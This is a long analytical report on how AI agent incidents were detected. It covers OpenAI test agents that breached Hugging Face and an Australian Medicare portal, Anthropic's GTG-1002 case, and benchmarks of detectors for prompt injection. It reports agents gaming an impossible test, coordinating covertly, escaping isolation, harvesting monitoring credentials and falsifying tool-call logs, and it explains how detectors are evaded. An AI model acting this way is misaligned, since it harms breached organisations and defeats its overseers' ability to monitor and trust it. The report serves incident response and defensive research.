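Copilot's audit log failed because it was missing some file names. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI had detailed records of what its AI agents were doing but still took weeks to act on them. In June, one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

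Detection can fail at three points: the event may not be recorded, nobody may examine the record, or someone may examine it but not escalate it to people who will stop the activity or warn those affected.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in isolated environments with the usual safeguards off, to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents assigned them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

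The first message on such a board dates from 12 May, during model training. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July at 04:38 UTC, when one of its production servers first returned internal data to an agent.

| Date (UTC) | Signal | Response | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described | 46 before |
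| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool flags network scanning | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI gets an alert after the package server fails | Staff find an intruder with administrator rights and rebuild the server | 6 before |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flags an intrusion | Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 after |
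| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual calls involving internal accounts | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compare their findings | 9 after |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed chance. Responders connected the scanning to the right test and knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the staff may have thought an alert about an apparent attack showed the test working as intended.

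The agents had gained administrator access to the package server the evening before that alert, and they kept it for almost nine days. They lost it after their heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July and staff discovered the unauthorised access while restoring service. Agents that used the server less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

OpenAI then quickly took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to the server software's developer the next day. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why messages between agents mattered, although on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore treated the incident as a flaw in one server. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again 47 hours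 after the rebuilt server came online. They had a new message board 16 hours after that.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from its own systems during the attack. The company monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding, with less focus on research runs like this one. The tool that raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July monitored networks and accounts rather than the models' reasoning. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, as did most of the attack, but OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its response.

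### How each company found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its system uses a language model to sort security telemetry and then correlates the signals that stand out, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company's 16 July announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says only that the detection happened "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day. Detection took at most 58 hours from the first access if it came before the cut-off, and at least 43 hours if "this week" began on that Monday.

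A high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This change suggests that a warning may have gone unanswered over the weekend.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, its agents' transcripts already contained the evidence of its involvement. A text search might have found it, since outside investigators later found it that way. OpenAI says it had no indication of a connection at the time. But Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, and OpenAI knew its own test agents had taken over a server less than two weeks earlier. Searching the transcripts would have been a reasonable precaution.

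The alert on 19 July was about agent activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, which might eventually have led it to OpenAI. Without the activity on 19 July, though, OpenAI might never have linked its agents to the attack through its own monitoring.

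OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but an attacker who could disable the sensors might have prevented the next alert.

### Working through 70,000 messages

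OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators reached these figures in several steps:

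1. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and directories from the server on 20 July. The agents had started their messages with the same two letters, so a search for those letters reduced the material to 1.2 million entries.
2. Most of these entries were fragments of longer files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a remainder that they could only estimate.
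3. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts for the board's location and found 1,196 that mentioned it. Together with an earlier, overlapping selection, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.
4. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action took place and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

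Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages.

Because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, METR could look for a motive. It concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal solutions. Network traffic logs could hardly have supported that conclusion. Written reasoning isn't reliable proof of a motive, but METR found the same aim in messages that agents sent one another.

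#### What the records may have missed

To check for missing transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Those transcripts recorded only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because restarts of the agents' environments had erased parts of many of them. Agents had also communicated in other places, but the investigators believe only a small minority of the messages were sent there.

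In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what ran. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have revealed the false records, just as it would not have revealed Copilot's missing file names. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, or if the two organisations counted different attempts.

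Agents may also have altered the message board. OpenAI copied it a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server. METR saw failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thinks significant changes are unlikely.

The use of AI for the analysis is a bigger weakness. METR's analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious action was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used in the analysis, had also taken part in the attack, where it accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates of scale rather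 than exact counts.

Hugging Face also used AI to read its records. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, partly from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Commercial American models initially refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, The Stack reports. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. METR encountered similar safeguards until OpenAI gave it access without them. A security team that plans to analyse its logs with a language model should check before an incident whether the model will read evidence of an attack.

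### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident started earlier but took much longer to come to light. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern time on 19 June (18 June UTC) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

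| Step | Date (Australian Eastern time) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35 hours 30 minutes |
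| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days 4 hours |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI was the first to notice the breach, during a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", including the agent's run in June. OpenAI had held the record of that run for almost eight weeks before anyone found the breach in it. If the Hugging Face attack had not prompted the review, the record might have stayed unexamined.

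The portal's operator may also have had a warning sign. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found another way in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Conventional monitoring can look for repeated refusals, but it is unclear whether the portal logged them. Services Australia had some logs, which its staff were using by 18 September to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI reported.

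The email then sat for a day and a half in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked in a "daily sweep". They spent the next four days, including a weekend, confirming the vulnerability, and rated the incident as low in impact. OpenAI's delay was much longer. Of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure, 83 had passed before OpenAI sent its email.

### Where detection failed

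The evidence supports assigning most of the delays to one of the three failures:

| Delay | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident: OpenAI, late May to 5 July | Examined but not escalated | Staff saw the message board in May and again on 27 June, but leaders still didn't know about it on 5 July |
| Hugging Face incident: OpenAI, 8 to 19 July | Recorded but not examined | The messages and transcripts existed, but OpenAI connected them with an attack only after the alert of 19 July |
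| Hugging Face incident: Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Unclear | Its telemetry contained the signals, but the time at which a person first saw them is uncertain |
| Medicare: OpenAI, 19 June to August | Recorded but not examined | A review of stored runs revealed the breach |
| Medicare: OpenAI, August to 10 September | Examined but not escalated | The security team had documented the breach but not told the portal's operator |
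| Medicare: Services Australia, 19 June to 10 September | Not recorded, or recorded but not examined | It learned of the breach from the email |

The response on 5 July is hard to classify in the table. Staff escalated the server compromise, and engineers fixed it. But staff didn't escalate the behaviour that led to it, so the same kind of agents were running again two days later.

None of OpenAI's delays clearly resulted from missing records. OpenAI is now adding sensors on individual machines, which suggests that it couldn't see everything it wanted to, but it doesn't attribute any part of the delay to a specific unlogged event. Acting on the June alert could have made much more difference than extra logging, which alone would probably have changed little.

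OpenAI was still able to find other victims months later from stored records. By October it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

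### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

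If these time limits had applied to the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. Each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time would also interrupt research, so the disruption depends on how many there are.

OpenAI says the new system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and using hindsight to improve its searches for such behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. An earlier page also wouldn't have been enough by itself, because OpenAI's staff had already received an alert and found the message board 14 days before the breach.

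The changes to escalation therefore seem more important. OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to pause a test. Under such a rule, the on-call staff on 27 June could not have treated the message board as a harmless side effect. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt every test of a given type at once, and adding tripwires and automated checks that its controls still work.

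### Criticism of the delays

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in both monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is still reviewing how staff handled them.

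In Australia, the criticism focused on the time between discovery and notification. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

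Wanting more facts might justify a delay of a few days, but not 29 days. During that time, OpenAI knew of a vulnerability in a government server that its operator didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have exploited it. OpenAI had moved much faster in July, when it reported the package server's vulnerability within a day and contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials.

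Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. As a result, he said, the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but the new case shows that the tests were still reaching outside systems.

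Outsiders have had little chance to examine why the July warnings failed. OpenAI limited the dates METR and Redwood could study, according to Fortune (2026). The agreed period formally started on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation process, so the researchers didn't assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. For the Hugging Face attack, such an investigation would need the on-call staff's records of what they knew on 27 June and whom they told.

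## How Anthropic found an espionage campaign in its own usage data

Besides monitoring their own agents, model providers have to look for customers who use their models to attack others. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who misuse AI. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

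### From detection to disclosure

Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't describe the signal further, so it's unclear whether a program or a person noticed the activity first. In its account of a congressional hearing that December, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

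Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They used Claude to work through the data, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and shared their findings with the authorities.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four. The US government wasn't among the organisations breached, but Anthropic wouldn't say whether the group had targeted the government. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly describes all 30 as breached.

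### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Anthropic's shorter web summary, which has the same title, applies the figure more broadly, to "the campaign". The summary puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, including whether to move from scanning a target to breaking in, and which data to take.

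The full report gives times for two parts of the operation. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. The human share of the time in these examples is about 1 to 14 per cent, so Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20 per cent must include other work or measure something besides time.

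A provider's usage data can also understate human work. Anthropic has a record of each request to Claude, but not of the day a person might spend checking Claude's findings in another program. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that this took a lot of human effort. The 80 to 90 per cent is best read as Claude's share of the hacking once that framework existed. Claude still saved the attackers a lot of labour, since Klein thinks the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

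Anthropic's web summary originally gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but a correction dated 14 November changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three requests a second, 3,000 requests would take nearly 17 minutes. The old figure is still in the SANS account. The corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each request, but a simple script could match it, so the rate doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself.

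Anthropic also cites a large disparity between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out. It takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Token counts alone could reveal such a disparity, but harmless work can produce one too.

### What the provider could see and the targets could not

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the attackers ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. They connected open-source hacking tools to Claude Code through MCP. Because the attackers' own software carried out Claude's tool calls, Anthropic's systems received the instructions and results but not the traffic between the attackers and their targets.

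Suppose the online shop had been one of the 30 targets:

| Event | What the shop could record | What Anthropic could record |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers choose their targets | Nothing | The instructions to Claude, and the other organisations named in them |
| Claude scans the shop's network | Connections from an unfamiliar address | The requested scan and the results returned to Claude |
| Claude tries a stolen password | A login to an employee's account | Where the password came from, if Claude found it, and which systems Claude tried it on |
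| Claude sorts the stolen data | At most, a large download | The data returned to Claude and how Claude categorised it |
| Another team uses the access later, without Claude | Logins and downloads | Nothing |

Strangers scan websites constantly, so the shop would have little reason to investigate one more scan. But Anthropic could see the same customer preparing to scan the shop, a bank and a ministry. That would justify a closer look at the instructions, though it wouldn't prove an attack, because legitimate security companies also test many clients.

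Anthropic's information about the shop's network would be second-hand. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. A transcript in which Claude reports a successful login doesn't establish a breach, so the shop's own login records would be better evidence. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions, but doesn't say how.

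Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the breached networks, so notifying the affected organisations probably helped them more than the bans did.

### How Anthropic monitors its customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases show how the monitoring has developed since GTG-1002.

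Anthropic checks customers' traffic with automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and prohibited. On its most capable models, the classifiers can also block a request immediately, for example one to develop ransomware. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus, partly to make it spread more easily. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic's staff investigated and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

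Investigators also try to link accounts that belong to the same organisation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. Anthropic looks for accounts that share a proxy service, which hides where a request comes from, and for other irregularities in account metadata. It then tries to attribute the group to one organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together.

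The content of a single conversation may not reveal the harm either. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible within any one exchange.

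Some cases begin with a tip. The research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection based on its behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring had evidently missed a daily operation that outsiders were already investigating.

Once investigators are confident, they ban the accounts, and where appropriate they notify victims and share their findings with governments and other AI companies. If Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access to Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require them to verify their identity. But bans may not last long. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks.

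The chance of finding a campaign like GTG-1002 depends on which signals the monitoring uses. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the accounts' activity with MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk actors. An alert based on the number of techniques would therefore not have singled out the group. It stood out because of how it had Claude chain the techniques together, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous sequences of actions.

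### What a provider cannot see

A provider's records can point to the wrong customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and other organisations using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. The attacker used these keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, rotating between keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. The owners knew what their software was supposed to be doing, so they could have noticed unexplained usage by monitoring token counts for each key.

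Sometimes the provider has no text to investigate. The life-science platform sent requests through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store conversations, usually for privacy. A classifier can in principle still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't read it later.

An operation may also use several providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for the personas' conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Each provider would have seen only its own part. Anthropic gave the details to the other companies. Sharing details this way is the main remedy, but it depends on at least one provider recognising the operation.

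No provider can monitor a model that attackers run on their own machines. The Wall Street Journal notes that hackers often choose open-source AI tools because they are free and can be modified to remove restrictions. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to build something in-house instead of using Claude, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. The group may have wanted that, but Anthropic's data can't show how unusual GTG-1002's choice was, because groups that use private models would not appear in it.

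The case shows that a provider can find a serious campaign in its usage data, connect accounts and warn organisations, but not how often this works. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only after the attacks had begun, and the number of similar campaigns it missed is unknown. The 832 accounts can't be used to estimate that number because they all belong to people Anthropic caught. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

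Anthropic goes beyond its evidence in suggesting that the case probably reflects how attackers use other companies' leading models too. That may well be true, but confirming it would require those companies' data.

### What outsiders could check

Much of the criticism of the November report was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domain names and file hashes that defenders can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

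Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps large organisations, but a business like the online shop probably has no such agreement. Existing tools might well detect the attackers' software, as Beaumont argued, but with the attackers' addresses, any company could have searched its old logs for a visit from them. Such searches matter because Anthropic's list of about 30 targets could include only those it found in Claude's usage data.

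Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold some indicators back. Publishing an address alerts the attackers, who can then stop using it, and the authorities may have wanted to watch it for longer. Klein said only that Anthropic hadn't wanted to share the indicators with the general public.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often humans had intervened, how reliable Claude's output was and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Anthropic could have helped answer those questions without naming a victim by publishing prompts, code samples and examples of failures.

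Outsiders also could do little to check the attribution to China. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that, according to the usage logs, the group mostly worked from 9 am to 6 pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. An attacker could fake such a schedule, though Klein said he had other evidence he couldn't disclose. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to "smear and slander" China.

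The case has drawn official attention but not independent confirmation. In its letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on the company's report and press coverage. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the record of the 17 December hearing, lists Logan Graham of Anthropic as a witness. The additional details in the study by Guru and colleagues also come from the company.

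Anthropic has since published more technical evidence about other cases. Its September 2026 report lists domains and network addresses, and WDBO notes that the report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Readers can also compare Anthropic's account of one operation, in which Russian-linked hackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests, with a report Microsoft published on the same method in July.

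The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked could check much of Anthropic's account against their own logs, but Anthropic didn't name them.

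## How well monitoring finds attacks

Nobody can calculate what share of campaigns like GTG-1002 Anthropic detects, because the number it missed is unknown. In an experiment, researchers plant the attacks themselves, so they can count the misses. Several such experiments from 2026 test the methods operators use to search their logs and traces.

### Five ways to search the records

The invoice attack on the online shop is a useful test case for monitoring. In that attack, hidden text made the support agent email 40 customers' details to a stranger.

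The simplest method is a fixed rule. The shop could set an alert for whenever the agent emails an address that belongs to neither a customer nor a known supplier, which would have caught the attack. A signature is a rule that looks for text from earlier attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". Both use few resources and are easy to explain to whoever receives the alert, but each covers only what its author thought of, and an attacker can evade a signature by rewording the attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested text patterns combined with two newer detectors on 30 attacks. The combination caught 22, including every attempt to steal data or misuse tools, but only one in six attempts to extract the system prompt. One of the added detectors raised false alarms on 339 harmless texts from 3 to 13.

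A classifier can estimate how likely a text is to be an attack. It can score users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's answers, so the shop could have run one on the invoice. Because it learns from examples, it can catch wording that no rule lists, but it may fail on attacks unlike its examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) focuses on the worst kind of miss, in which a real attack gets a low score and other software treats that score as evidence of safety. It also argues that a test should score a planted instruction inside its document. A classifier that recognises the instruction alone may still overlook it among three pages of prices. A classifier that reads only the invoice also can't detect whether the agent followed the instruction.

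A statistical baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, such as which tools it calls, in what order and how often. If an agent summarises invoices and most summaries need no tools, a customer search followed by an email would stand out, however the attacker had worded the text hidden in the invoice. But if the hidden text only told the agent to put a different bank account in its summary, the attack would not stand out, because the sequence of steps would be normal.

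A language model can also read the trace and judge whether each action serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, works this way. Searching for customers with large orders doesn't help to summarise an invoice, so such a monitor should flag the search. The attack would be harder to detect if the employee had asked the agent to email the supplier and the hidden text had changed only the address.

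Finally, the shop could plant decoys, such as the honeytokens OWASP recommends. It could add a fake customer with a large recent order to its database and alert on any outgoing email that contains her details. The attacker's search would have returned her along with the real customers. But the decoy wouldn't have helped against the attack with the changed bank account.

Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots, which are entire decoy systems, in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed what to look for and in 19 per cent when it didn't. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites another finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally hardened one without them,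 so it is also unclear how much decoys add to a system that is already well protected.

### Detectors on agent traces

To measure detection, researchers need many traces with known attacks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 traces, written with an open model, that cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them, the agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool's output. In another 1,500, it encounters such an instruction but does not follow it. The rest are harmless, including 1,500 "hard negatives" whose legitimate content resembles an attack. The language model used to check the data misclassified hard negatives as attacks.

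The successful attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent takes one or two steps toward the attacker's goal, then returns to its task. In a delayed execution, the agent continues with its task for a while before acting on the injected instruction. A simple statistical model that used only surface features found 88 per cent of the full hijacks, 8 per cent of the partial ones and 23 per cent of the delayed ones.

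In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) then trained a detector on this data. DriftNet converts each logged step into numbers that represent its meaning, records whether the action targets someone outside the user's known contacts, and processes the steps in order. They tested it on 1,722 traces of tasks not used in its training. It missed 12 of 775 attacks. It raised 14 false alarms on 729 harmless traces and none on the 218 traces in which the agent had resisted an attack. It found 98.6 per cent of the partial hijacks and 93.2 per cent of the delayed ones, and usually located the exact step at which the attack had entered.

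These are excellent results, but one model wrote both the training data and the test data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that looking up the fictional people and companies in the traces was enough to classify 86 per cent of the traces correctly. A detector could therefore score well by learning how the data were made.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked whether detectors trained on AgentDrift work elsewhere. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Attacks had succeeded in 2,294 of the recorded runs they used, and 392 runs contained no attack. Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing. That included their own reconstruction of DriftNet's design, which had been nearly perfect on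 AgentDrift. (They couldn't test the original because its code isn't public.)

AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither data set, did much better on AgentDojo. The table shows how often each detector found attacks and how often it flagged harmless traces. AgentDrift's harmless traces include hard negatives, which are easily mistaken for attacks.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks found | False alarms |
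|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.9% |
| Statistical model of tool counts and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
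| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same prompt produced eight times as many false alarms on one data set as on the other. A company can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own agents.

#### Attackers who adapt

The attackers in these experiments didn't change their methods to avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues tried one simple change, adding 1,200 characters to each planted text in AgentDrift. The statistical model then found 3.3 per cent of attacks, down from 77.1 per cent, and the neural network found none. Both had relied on the length of the tools' outputs, which the attacker controls. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer text would still fool an agent, so the result shows a weakness in the detectors rather than a complete attack. Only one of the eleven published evaluations they audited included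 attackers who adapted.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests what happens when the defender adapts in turn. Its attack pages show pop-ups containing instructions meant for web agents. Retraining an existing detector, WARD-2B, on these pages cut the share of successful attacks from 91.5 per cent to zero for one of the two agents tested and from 87.0 per cent to zero for the other.

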